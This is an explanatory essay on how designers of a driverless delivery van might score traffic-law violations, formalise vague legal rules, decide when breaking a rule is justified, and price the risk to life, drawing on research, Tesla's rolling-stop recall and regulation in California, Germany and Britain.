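The summed excess differs between the first two rows but is the same for the last two. It measures how much extra ground the van covered by speeding, which is 333 m in both cases. Most people would consider a minute at 70 km/h worse, and squaring the excess gives it a worse score, although nothing in the statute supports squaring.

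The worst margin suits rules where the harm comes from a single moment. Suppose the van leaves one cyclist 60 cm too little room on one trip, and on another leaves each of six cyclists 15 cm too little. The second trip scores better on worst margin (15 cm against 60 cm), but worse on the sum (90 cm against 60 cm). *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores driving systems on 19 formal objectives, uses the worst value for distance from other vehicles and offers the sum as an alternative. It warns that the choice can change which trajectory ranks higher. For driving on the wrong side of the road, it adds up the violation over time, which makes sense because every further second there adds danger.

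The sum is also better for training because the penalty can be applied at the step where the speeding happens. If only the worst margin counts, a van that has touched 52 km/h once can stay at 52 for the rest of the trip with no further penalty. But if the program sums raw readings without multiplying each by the time between them, a car that records ten readings a second gets ten times the penalty of one that records a single reading a second for the same speeding.

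Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, criticise the standard measures because each captures either the size of a violation or its duration. Their own measure adds the two together. A weight w converts duration into the units of the violation:

violation = size + w × share of the planning period for which it lasts

With w = 10 and a period of ten minutes, the three cases in the table score about 2, 12 and 21, which is probably the order most people would choose, although someone has to set w. The researchers also considered measures that average over time, and found them misleading when a formula combines several rules. If one rule is violated by 100 and another is satisfied by 0.1, the average is about −50, half the size of the actual violation.

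Raw robustness is +2 at 48 km/h and +10 at 40 km/h, so training that raises it would reward the van for driving ever more slowly, even when it is already within the limit. Halder and colleagues avoid this by counting only negative values, so lawful trips receive no penalty. They also sort violations into bands, because exceeding the limit by 0.5 km/h is practically the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much more serious. The bands stop the planner from giving up something useful to correct a trivial excess.

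### When the law gives no number

A speed limit comes with a number, but "keep a safe distance" doesn't. For motorways, Maierhofer and colleagues interpret it as the gap a vehicle needs to avoid a collision if the one in front suddenly brakes to a stop:

safe gap = v²/(2a) − u²/(2b) + v × t

Here v, a and t are the rear vehicle's speed, maximum deceleration and reaction time, and u and b are the front vehicle's speed and maximum deceleration. The first term is the rear vehicle's braking distance, the second is the front vehicle's, and the third is the distance the rear vehicle travels before it reacts.

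The researchers set a at 10 m/s², b at 10.5 m/s² and the reaction time t at 0.3 seconds. If the van follows a car and both drive at 50 km/h, the legal gap is 4.6 m. With a reaction time of one second, which is closer to a human driver's, the gap is 14.3 m, about three times as long. The researchers took the 0.3 seconds from a list they label "user-defined parameters", and they took many other numbers from the same kind of list.

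| Legal idea | Measurable version | Number the researchers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a stop sign | time at a standstill | 3 s |
| Stopping at a yellow light if possible | hardest braking required | 4 m/s² |
| Restoring the gap after another car cuts in | time allowed | 3 s |
| Driving so slowly that it impedes traffic | shortfall from the speed the vehicle could drive | 54 km/h |
| Congestion | vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less | 3 |

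At every junction with traffic lights, the van's response to a yellow light depends on the braking rate set in the rule. At 50 km/h, a van braking at 4 m/s² stops in 24 m, so it must stop if it is 30 m from the junction when the light turns yellow and may continue if it is 20 m away.

Legislators could supply such numbers. The group draws on court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers, and the engineers choose the numbers those sources don't provide. Even if they choose well, their choice then works like legislation for every car trained on the formula.

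One way to avoid false precision is to write each rule twice. In a project described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), a carmaker, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems formalised 111 German rules for motorway driving. Because many terms are vague, each rule has one version that detects certain compliance and another that detects a certain breach. For the van at 50 km/h, a gap above 15 m might count as certain compliance and a gap below 5 m as a certain breach. Between those distances the law is unclear, but an objective still needs a score. A penalty that grows as the gap shrinks is a reasonable choice, because it avoids a sudden change in the score at a threshold no court has set.

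"Drive with due care" is harder to score because no single quantity measures it. The practical approach is to list conditions that a careful driver would meet. One is being able to stop within the distance the driver can see, which is already part of the Munich group's speed rule. Suppose the van can see 20 m past a parked lorry. If it reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s², it can stop in time from 62 km/h, so the 50 km/h limit is the stricter rule. On a wet road, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the highest safe speed falls to about 43 km/h. Any such list leaves something out, such as slowing down for a child who is chasing a ball on the pavement, so the van can satisfy every condition and still drive carelessly.

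### What the German formulas cover and how drivers scored

Maierhofer and colleagues present nine rules for motorways. They tested eight of them on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles. They left out the other rule, which covers vehicles joining from a slip road, because the recordings contained none.

| Motorway rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
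| Keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left, with exceptions | 99.17% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| Do not stop, reverse or make a U-turn; form an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All eight rules | 36.56% |

Nobody in the recordings stopped or turned round, and no situation required an emergency lane, so the scores of 100% show only that the formulas raise no false alarms. The score for impeding traffic is also less impressive than it looks, because a car that could drive at 130 km/h breaks that rule only at 76 km/h or below.

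Within a few seconds, 63% of the vehicles broke at least one rule. The violations were spread across many vehicles, since the separate violation rates add up to only about 65%, which means very few vehicles broke more than one rule. The speed rule includes the 80 km/h limit for lorries, so not all of the 22% that broke it exceeded a posted limit. The safe-distance formula assumed that drivers react in 0.3 seconds, and even fewer vehicles would have passed with a realistic human reaction time.

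The recordings alone can't show whether an objective should penalise behaviour this common. Most drivers may violate a formula because they are breaking the law, because the formula is stricter than the law, or because its predicates contain errors. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) translated German rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic, and a test on public traffic data exposed errors in the predicates. A high violation rate is therefore a reason to look at individual cases before training on the formula. Maierhofer and colleagues expect that automated cars can keep to the rules without holding up traffic, because they react faster than people.

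For junctions, Maierhofer and colleagues cover stop signs, traffic lights, priority signs, left turns and the German rule that traffic from the right goes first where nothing else regulates the junction. Almost all vehicles at the two recorded junctions obeyed the rules on priority and left turns. Simulated vehicles that behaved at random violated the traffic-light rule at a rate of about 18%, mostly by stopping slightly too late, so this figure is not evidence about real drivers.

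These formulas leave out pedestrians, cyclists, crossings, buses and signals from police officers, and they assume that the vehicle has a clear view of the junction. Those gaps would matter little on a motorway, but they are serious for a van in a town because the rules leave out the people it is most likely to injure. A perfect score would mean only that the van had behaved lawfully towards other vehicles.

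The formulas also give little information about conflicts between rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a small model of states and timings, then running several models together to find rules that conflict. Deciding which of the conflicting rules to follow is a separate problem, which later sections discuss.

### Other countries and new laws

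Researchers have formalised traffic law piecemeal. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) lists earlier projects that cover one safe-distance rule from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, three German overtaking rules, and the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. The Vienna Convention seems a natural starting point because many countries base their traffic laws on it, but it is less specific than national law, so formulas based on it leave more numbers unspecified. Rizaldi and Althoff, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, formalised some of the convention's motorway rules and argued that a car that provably always satisfies the rules can't be held responsible for a collision.

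Some differences between countries are easy to handle. The Munich group says its motorway rules need only minor adjustments for driving on the left, and developers can reuse predicates such as "standing" anywhere. Other differences change the structure of a rule. In Germany, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping if there is a green arrow sign, so the traffic-light formula contains an exception for that sign. Developers have to check whether each exception exists in the next country and what triggers it.

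Some changes in the law also require changes to the objective. If the town lowers its limit from 50 to 30 km/h, an updated map may be enough, provided the van's network receives the current limit as an input and has trained with many different limits. But if a new law requires 1.5 m of space when overtaking a cyclist, the objective needs a new term and the van needs more training. Until then, the van will follow the old law, even if its score is high.

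Databases of machine-readable traffic rules could make updates easier, according to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of legal compliance in automated driving. The US Federal Highway Administration began work on a prototype database in 2021. In one system in the survey, the car recognises the scene, looks up the rules that apply and removes any manoeuvre that would break them. Because the rules are stored outside the trained network, they can be updated without retraining it. The database still has to be complete, and the survey describes encoding a whole traffic code as arduous.

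In their work on ships, *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) let regulators refine a formal list of legal priorities as the law develops. They prove that a refinement can rule out behaviour but never permit behaviour that was unlawful before. This guarantee helps when the law becomes stricter, but not when a new law allows something that used to be an offence.

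### Translation by language models

Translating rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to translate 20 rules into Prolog, a programming language made up of logical facts and rules. The 20 rules come from German court decisions about the solid white line. They include simple bans, such as not using the oncoming lane to overtake, and more detailed points, such as when properly stored cargo may stick out over the line.

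The team compared three methods and checked every translation by hand. The model got 12 of 20 right when given 19 worked examples and the rules in ordinary language. It got 11 right when the researchers first rewrote the rules in a restricted form of English designed to reduce ambiguity. In the third method, they gave the model no examples but told it to identify who must do what under which conditions, describe the road scene in full, convert this into logic and then set out the result with an explanation. It then got 15 right.

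The third method's lead over the ordinary-language method, 75% to 60%, is less solid than it looks. It succeeded on four rules where the other method failed and failed on one where the other succeeded, so a different set of 20 rules could easily narrow the gap. All the rules also concern one road marking. The error rates are probably out of date, since GPT-4.1 is well behind current models.

In one rule about lanes for traffic going straight ahead or turning left, the ordinary-language method wrote "and" where the rule needed "or". This kind of mistake can produce a formula that runs without an error message but applies to the wrong lanes. All three methods failed on a rule that a driver must not begin to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. They lost the connection between the narrow lane and the ban. All three also failed on a rule that a pedestrian may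 trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. That rule is about what one person may expect of others, which is hard to express as a limit on a driver's actions.

Some errors arose because the target language, Prolog, has no built-in operators for time, so the model tended to turn "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban. Translating into temporal logic could avoid this. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses a language model that reasons step by step to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic, and a person checks the result. Zin and colleagues describe its accuracy on a curated set of rules as strong.

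GPT-4.1 usually translated "safe distance" as a predicate called "safe_distance" and gave no number, which is faithful to the law but useless for scoring a trip. A better model or target language would not settle what the distance should be, because the statute doesn't specify one. A model could suggest a figure, but someone with the authority to do so would still have to approve it. People also have to be able to read the formula they are approving. Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret temporal logic, which is a good reason to keep the plain-language version of each rule beside its formula.

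## Deciding when the car may break a traffic rule

Halfway to the shop, the van comes up behind a parked lorry that blocks its lane. The van can only pass by crossing a solid line into the oncoming lane, which is empty. In this example, the town's traffic code makes no exception for obstructions. A formula like those in the previous section would record the crossing as a breach, but the designers would still have to decide whether the van should cross.

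### Ways past a parked lorry

They could rule out crossing the line altogether. Strict obedience is easy to state and to check, and Manas and colleagues think a company could reduce its liability by proving that its cars obey every law except in emergencies. But the van would have to wait until the lorry's driver came back, which could take a minute or an hour. Waiting may also be unsafe, because drivers stuck behind the van may pull out around both vehicles with a worse view of the oncoming lane than the van had. If a child runs into the road and the van can avoid her only by swerving over the line, hardly anyone would want it to obey the rule. A human driver who swerved could plead necessity, a legal defence for breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm.

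Another option is to write the exceptions down. One framework in the survey by Manas and colleagues has a base rule against crossing a solid line and an exception for cautiously passing a stalled vehicle. A monitoring program can then record each crossing as justified or not, and lawyers can read the exception and object to it.

An exception that lets a van break a traffic rule to pass a stalled vehicle "with caution" is hard to word. A lorry making a delivery hasn't stalled, so the designers need a broader test. If they count any vehicle that has stood still for 30 seconds, the van will pull out past lorries waiting at a red light, but if they require five minutes, it will wait that long behind one that has plainly broken down. "With caution" is as vague as "safe distance", and the exception doesn't cover other obstacles the van may meet, such as a fallen tree. It also has no legal force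 unless legislators adopt it, so the van would still be breaking the law, as its designers had planned.

The van's objective already handles this differently, by deducting 6 points for a breach and 1 point per minute. The van therefore crosses the line whenever doing so is predicted to save more than six minutes. This works for fallen trees and for anything else the designers didn't foresee. But the formula ignores why the van saves time, so crossing the line to jump a queue scores the same as crossing it to pass a broken-down lorry if both save six minutes.

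Designers could instead let the car offset the penalty for breaking a rule by reducing danger, but never by saving time. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 regulations, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, make a similar distinction for driverless heavy trucks. A truck may take an alternative to its approved route only if it has to keep moving for safety, not for a commercial reason.

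The van could also ask a person. The same regulations require companies with driverless cars to certify that each car has a link to remote support, and to describe what happens if the link fails. A remote worker watching the van's cameras might notice that the lorry's driver is closing the doors and about to leave. But calling a remote worker only changes who decides, and a company that instructs its staff to cross whenever the road is clear has still written an exception to the rule.

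The objective also needs a penalty for each call. Without one, the van will call at every delivery lorry. Fifty vans each making two two-minute calls an hour create 200 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep more than three people busy without a break. If the penalty for a call is more than the 6 points for a breach, the van scores better by crossing without calling.

A call is no help when a child runs out, because the van has only a second or two to react, but there is plenty of time for one when the van is stuck behind the lorry. It therefore makes sense to use a written exception for immediate danger and a call for obstructions. A penalty that saving a few minutes can outweigh is the hardest option to defend, because it lets the van break rules for convenience.

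### Why a fine is a poor measure of illegality

If designers use the fine as the penalty because legislators have already set it, the van may break the law to save money. Suppose crossing the line carries a $200 fine, the police catch 2% of offenders, and the shop charges $10 for a late delivery. The expected fine is 0.02 × $200, or $4, so an objective that counts money scores crossing as $6 better than arriving late. With 500 vans that each face this choice once a day, the company would pay about $2,000 a day in fines and avoid $5,000 in late fees.

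| Penalty in the objective | Late fee | Better-scoring choice |
|---|---|---|
| $200 with a 2% chance of being caught: $4 | $10 | cross |
| $200 with a 5% chance of being caught: $10 | $10 | tie |
| $200 for every breach | $10 | wait |
| $200 for every breach | $250 | cross |

The chance of being caught depends on how many police officers are nearby, not on how bad the offence is. An objective that multiplies the fine by this chance will favour breaking rules on roads the police rarely visit. Designers can easily avoid this, because the van records its own driving and the objective can count the full $200 fine for every violation. But as the last row shows, the van will still break the rule if the late fee is large enough.

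The full fine doesn't measure harm either, because legislators set it for people who may also face a driving ban or higher insurance premiums. Knox and colleagues point out that penalties leave out the cost of an offence to others, including the police and courts that deal with it. Adding those costs brings back the risk of double counting, because the collision term may already include some of them.

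Knox and colleagues also note that legal penalties come in different units, such as fines, time lost to the police and the courts, and prison terms, with no obvious conversion between them. They suggest expressing every attribute in money, perhaps by asking what people would pay for each outcome. An hour in court might then cost $30 in lost wages. At that rate a week in prison would come to $5,040, but many people would pay far more to avoid it, and how much they could pay would depend on their wealth.

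Nobody can imprison a driverless van, so an objective that counted only the penalties actually imposed on the van or its owner might give little or no weight to offences that legislators punish with prison. The designers would have to base each penalty on what the rule protects. They would also need a separate list of laws and penalties for every region where the van drives.

### Whether to copy common offences

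Human drivers break some rules so often that a car that never breaks them stands out. Suppose traffic on a 5 km stretch of the van's route has ten vehicles per kilometre and moves at 58 km/h, although the limit is 50. If the van keeps to the limit, about eight vehicles catch up with it, and each has to slow down or overtake. If the van drives at 58 km/h, no vehicles catch up with it. The argument for matching traffic is that each of those encounters carries some risk, which the van causes by being slow.

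Manas and colleagues warn that aggressive drivers may exploit a car that follows the rules too strictly. At a junction where all four roads have stop signs, people expect a waiting car to edge forward to signal that it means to go, and a car that never does might wait indefinitely. Courts also judge what is reasonable partly by what people normally do. In one project in the survey, researchers allowed cars to exceed speed limits by 5% to match real enforcement. With a 50 km/h limit, that would permit 52.5 km/h, well below the traffic's 58 km/h.

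However, the limit still applies when a police officer ignores a driver doing 52 km/h, and no legislature has permitted car companies to commit the offences that officers overlook. A company that builds speeding into an objective also makes that choice for every car it sells, not just for one trip as a driver does. The van would carry about 35% more energy into a collision at 58 km/h than at 50. A pedestrian who steps out would bear much of that extra risk, while the drivers behind would save time. If enough cars match the traffic, the fastest human drivers will set the speed for everyone, whereas a large fleet that kept to the limit might slow the traffic down.

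Crash figures are needed to tell whether a slower van causes more harm than a faster one, and Manas and colleagues give none when they discuss it. They call the tension between lawful and natural driving unresolved. Even if being overtaken is dangerous, the van shouldn't necessarily match the traffic exactly. The safest speed might be 53 km/h, or the van might do better to keep to 50 and pull in now and then to let the queue pass. The argument for breaking the rule is more convincing at the four-way stop, where edging forward at walking pace puts nobody in much danger and the alternative may be not moving at all.

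### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020, Tesla deliberately added a common traffic offence, the "rolling stop", to the test version of its Full Self-Driving software. The feature let cars pass through an all-way stop, a junction with stop signs on every road, without stopping. Tesla described the feature in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator.

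The function worked only if the driver had switched it on, the car was moving at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h) and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. The car also needed a good enough view and had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise it came to a complete stop. The exception was written down and quite careful, but Tesla had made it itself.

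Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided the next day to recall 53,822 cars. A software update disabled the function. According to the recall report, an estimated 100% of those cars had the defect, as expected when the defect is a design decision. The report also states that entering the junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision, and that Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022), although the speed given in the recall report is almost three times as high.

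The absence of known crashes is weak evidence of safety without a count of how often the cars made rolling stops. The conditions for a rolling stop also depended on what the car had detected. A complete stop gives a car more time to detect a cyclist it has missed, and the rolling stop removed that time when the software had detected nobody.

Tesla's rolling-stop function required that no relevant cars were moving nearby, so the argument about matching traffic does little to justify it. The remaining argument is the time saved. A car that brakes and pulls away at 2 m/s² loses a little over a second by stopping instead of rolling through at 9 km/h, plus the time it stands still. With the three-second stop from the previous section, the total is about four seconds, or 0.07 points in the van's objective, which almost any penalty for the breach would outweigh.

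A year after that recall, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test software. The examples in the regulator's notice again included not coming to a complete stop, along with driving straight on from a turn-only lane and not always following speed limits (Fortune, 2023). Removing an exception from the settings doesn't guarantee that a car stops, because its network may have learned from recorded drivers to roll through.

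### Letting the owner choose

The rolling stop was also an early case of a driver choosing how closely the car should follow the law. *Why Self-Driving Cars Need 'Morality' Settings* (Vanian, 2019) reported a broader proposal by Omoju Miller, a machine learning engineer at GitHub. Owners would pick a mode for their car, and someone who enjoyed speeding and cutting in could choose an aggressive one. If the car then hit another, the owner would be liable.

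Such a setting could change the weights in the objective. If a brisk mode counts each minute as 10 points instead of 1, the van will commit a 6-point breach to save more than 36 seconds. A setting could also change only how quickly the car accelerates or how often it changes lanes, without making it more willing to break the law. That version raises few legal problems, though it can still affect safety.

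Miller's proposal lets people decide how much they value their time, and liability gives them a reason to be careful. But a pedestrian on a crossing has no say in the mode of an approaching car, and compensation doesn't undo an injury. A delivery firm could also treat the expected compensation as a business cost, much like the fine in the van example. Regulators may not allow such a setting even if the owner consents to it. Tesla withdrew the rolling stop after two meetings with the regulator, although each driver had to switch it on.

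### What the law requires and who answers for a breach

When Vanian wrote, no specific law settled whether the owner, the maker or the technology provider was liable when a self-driving car crashed. Legislators have since given companies much of the responsibility for a driverless car's conduct.

The California regulations require a manufacturer to certify that its system is designed to follow the state's Vehicle Code and local ordinances, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of people in the car or other road users. This exception covers swerving to avoid a child, but not crossing the line to save six minutes. If drivers behind the van are pulling out dangerously around it, the manufacturer could argue that moving on is safer, but the regulations don't specify how much safer it must be. The certificate also concerns the system's design, so it doesn't by itself make a particular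 crossing lawful.

The manufacturer must update the software by the date a change in traffic law takes effect, so a van in California could not keep using an old overtaking distance while its developers retrained the network.

Until recently, Californian police had no good way to act on an offence by a driverless car, and such cars had "gotten away with it", according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an apparent violation can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, or 24 if the officer marks the violation as a danger to others. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may dispute it.

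That section mentions no fine. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department investigates and may restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company can't fix the problem. Failing to pass on a notice can also put the permit at risk (California DMV, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The department can also impose narrower limits, such as on the size of a fleet or the speed of its cars (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Manufacturers need insurance or other proof that they can pay what a court awards for injuries and damage.

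Britain is at an earlier stage. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". The UK government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, proposes ten principles for judging whether a vehicle meets this standard. The law firm CMS gave the consultation's closing date as 9 September 2026 and expects the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027.

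The first of the draft principles is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, with no exception like California's. The third is that they should act in a way that suits the context to avoid or minimise harm, which would support the swerve. The draft doesn't rank the principles, so it's unclear what a vehicle should do when they conflict. The draft is consistent with the strict view in the dispute about human habits. Its safety standard is a careful and competent human driver, and any human data used to judge a vehicle should sufficiently represent drivers who are sober and attentive and who "follow traffic rules".

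Such drivers may be hard to find. Most vehicles in the German motorway recordings broke at least one formal rule. Discarding the recordings of those vehicles would remove most of the data, but a developer who kept them would need to explain which breaches don't matter. The draft wording concerns how officials judge safety, and it's unclear whether it also covers the recordings developers use for training.

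The regulated company that has to keep the vehicle up to the legal standard would be responsible for meeting the British principles. For a journey with nobody in charge on board, such as the van's, a licensed operator would also have general responsibility for problems on the way.

Germany gave this decision to a remote human when it amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021. If a driverless vehicle can continue only by breaking traffic law, like the van behind the parked lorry, it must put itself in a low-risk state and propose a manoeuvre to a technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve it.

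California's approach is the hardest to translate into a penalty. Because there is no fine, the calculation that gave $4 for crossing the line now gives $0, yet the company could lose its permit if it receives enough notices. Suppose the first 20 notices bring no sanction and the 21st halts the fleet, at a cost of $1 million. Spreading that cost evenly over the 21 notices gives about $47,600 per notice. If officers see 2% of breaches, each breach costs about $950, or 95 times the late fee. But the cost of one more breach actually depends on how many notices the rest of the fleet has already received, and an objective that scores each trip separately leaves that number out.

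## Deciding how much risk to life a trip may carry

The van can obey every traffic rule and still kill someone. On a wet road, with half a second to react and braking at 5 m/s², it needs 26 m to stop from a lawful 50 km/h. If a child runs out 15 m ahead, braking alone won't stop it in time. From 20 km/h the van needs 6 m, and even at walking pace it needs almost a metre. Driving slower reduces the danger, but only leaving the van parked removes it, and then the shop may send somebody to fetch the parcels by car, which carries its own risk. So any objective that makes the van leave the depot involves some chance of a death. If the designers don't choose that chance deliberately, it will follow from weights they picked for other reasons.

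The quantity to choose is expected harm. For each thing that might go wrong, the designers multiply its probability p by its severity s, and they add up the results:

expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

On one street, the van might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $500 scrape and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone, which the designers count as a $13 million loss. The scrape adds 5 cents to the expected cost of driving down the street, and the death adds 13 cents. Many published rewards use the same penalty for every collision, which would give the risk of death only one ten-thousandth the weight of the risk of a scrape. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights*, found that research on driving decisions usually estimates how likely a collision is and often overlooks how bad it would be.

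Designers can limit expected harm by putting a price on it, by capping it per kilometre, or by requiring the car to do less harm than human drivers.

### A price on risk

Governments use the value of a statistical life to price small risks of death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, 100,000 people would pay an average of $50 each to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. This figure measures what people would pay to reduce a small risk, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

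The US Department of Transportation (DOT) valued a statistical life at $11.6 million for 2020 and now uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). The increase reflects higher prices and incomes, not a new method. DOT also sets a value for travel time, as its *Economic Values Used in Analyses* explains, so official figures exist for both the risk to life and the travel time that the van must trade off.

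The dollar value to assign to a life is uncertain. In *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013*, DOT set it at $9.1 million but told analysts to repeat their calculations with $5.2 million and $12.9 million. Viscusi found in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* that selective reporting distorts the published estimates, and that picking the "best" ones makes the distortion worse. His corrected average was $8.1 million.

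With round figures of $30 an hour and $13 million a life, a minute is worth 50 cents, and the death risk that one saved minute justifies is:

$0.50 ÷ $13,000,000 ≈ 0.00000004

That is about 1 in 26 million. The van's objective deducts 1 point per minute, so at these prices it should deduct 26 million points for a death. The earlier examples deducted a flat 1,000 points for any crash, which would be enough only if fewer than one crash in 26,000 killed someone.

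### The best speed at that price

Now take an open road where the van can choose its speed. Driving faster saves time and raises the risk of death, so the cost of a kilometre at speed v is:

C(v) = w/v + L × r × (v/80)⁴

Here w is the value of an hour ($30), L is the value of a life ($13 million) and r is the number of deaths per kilometre at 80 km/h (7.5 per billion). The table rounds costs to the nearest cent.

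| Speed (km/h) | Time cost per km | Death cost per km | Total | Deaths per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50¢ | 3¢ | 53¢ | 2.4 |
| 70 | 43¢ | 6¢ | 49¢ | 4.4 |
| 79 | 38¢ | 9¢ | 47¢ | 7.1 |
| 90 | 33¢ | 16¢ | 49¢ | 12.0 |
| 100 | 30¢ | 24¢ | 54¢ | 18.3 |

At the best speed, going slightly faster would save exactly as much in time as it added in risk. Setting the slope of C to zero gives:

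v = (80⁴ × w ÷ (4 × L × r))^(1/5) ≈ 79 km/h

If the designers double the value of a life, the best speed falls to 69 km/h. A 10 km trip then takes about 67 seconds longer, and deaths per kilometre fall by 43%.

The total cost hardly changes between 70 and 90 km/h, yet deaths almost triple. A designer who sets the weights somewhat wrong would therefore see little change in the van's score, but people along the road would face a very different risk.

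The result depends on every number and on the shape of the formula.

| Assumption | Best speed if it changes |
|---|---|
| An hour is worth $30 | 50 km/h at $3 an hour |
| A death costs $13 million | 78 km/h at DOT's current $14.2 million |
| 7.5 deaths per billion km at 80 km/h | 69 km/h if the road is twice as deadly |
| Risk grows with the fourth power of speed | 99 km/h if it grows with the square |
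| Injuries, damage and fuel cost nothing | 69 km/h if they double the cost of risk at every speed |
| The van holds a steady speed on a clear road | no single best speed in stop-and-go traffic |

The base rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 7.5 per billion km, is an American average. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatality rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. The average covers all kinds of road, so using it as the rate at 80 km/h is a simplification. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson derived the fourth-power rule of thumb from the effects of changing speed limits. It describes the average speed of all traffic and may not hold for one van among other vehicles.

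The value of an hour is as uncertain, because the van carries no passengers. If the shop loses only $3 when its parcels arrive an hour late, the formula gives a best speed of 50 km/h. At $30 an hour, it gives a higher speed, which would be illegal in a town with a 50 km/h limit. This is a good reason not to rely on the price of risk alone to keep the van lawful.

### Consent and the size of the fleet

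The people in the Congressional Research Service's example pay for their own safety. A pedestrian on the van's route loses a little of her safety, without being asked, so that somebody else can save a minute. Most people both walk past vans and receive parcels, so over the years the average resident may share both the risk and the benefit. But a child who walks to school every day is exposed to the risk and receives few parcels.

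Another reply is that elected authorities already accept some deaths in return for faster travel whenever they set a speed limit above walking pace. Pedestrians consent to this in the same loose sense that citizens consent to any law. But a delivery firm that picks its own value for a life lacks that authority. This reply supports using the official figure and publishing it. It doesn't settle how much each person's risk should count, which the next section discusses.

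A separate worry is that tiny risks add up. Suppose 500 vans each make 20 runs a day and accept a 1 in 26 million risk of a death to save one minute on every run. That risk would kill about one person every seven years. A defender of this trade-off would answer that the minutes add up too. For each expected death, the fleet saves 26 million minutes, or about 49 years, which is roughly how much life a 30-year-old victim would lose.

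People disagree about whether such scattered benefits can be added together at all. The view that no number of people saving a minute each can justify a death would, if applied consistently, reduce all traffic to a crawl, because almost any increase in speed saves time but causes more deaths. But anyone who accepts the addition has to accept that even a well-designed fleet will kill people at a predictable rate. The firm should at least state the expected number of deaths a year for the whole fleet, because a per-trip risk makes those deaths easy to ignore.

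### A ceiling per kilometre

With a ceiling on risk, designers don't have to put a price on a life. If the limit is 5 deaths per billion km, the van in the speed calculation may drive no faster than 72 km/h, however late it is. The rule is easy to explain to the public and applies equally to every trip.

That equality is also a weakness, because a delivery of urgent medicine is allowed no more risk than a box of crisps. Below the ceiling, the objective doesn't reward extra safety, even where it would add only a second or two to the trip. The ceiling also still implies a price on life. A designer who valued an hour at $30 and a life at about $21 million would likewise keep the van to 72 km/h.

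A ceiling on deaths per km can also rule out the safer route. Suppose the ceiling is 4.5 deaths per billion km, and the van can take either a 10 km main road with a rate of 5 or a 16 km detour with a rate of 4. The ceiling allows only the detour, but the detour's total risk is 6.4 in 100 million, against 5 in 100 million for the main road. A ceiling per trip would correct this. If the ceiling applies to the average over a trip, quiet stretches of road let the van take more risk outside the school. A ceiling that applies at every moment prevents that, but the van then has to estimate its risk of killing someone second by second, with very little evidence to check the estimate against.

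### Doing better than human drivers

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting a human driving record" that kills on a large scale. Many people, however, would be satisfied if these vehicles killed fewer people than human drivers do.

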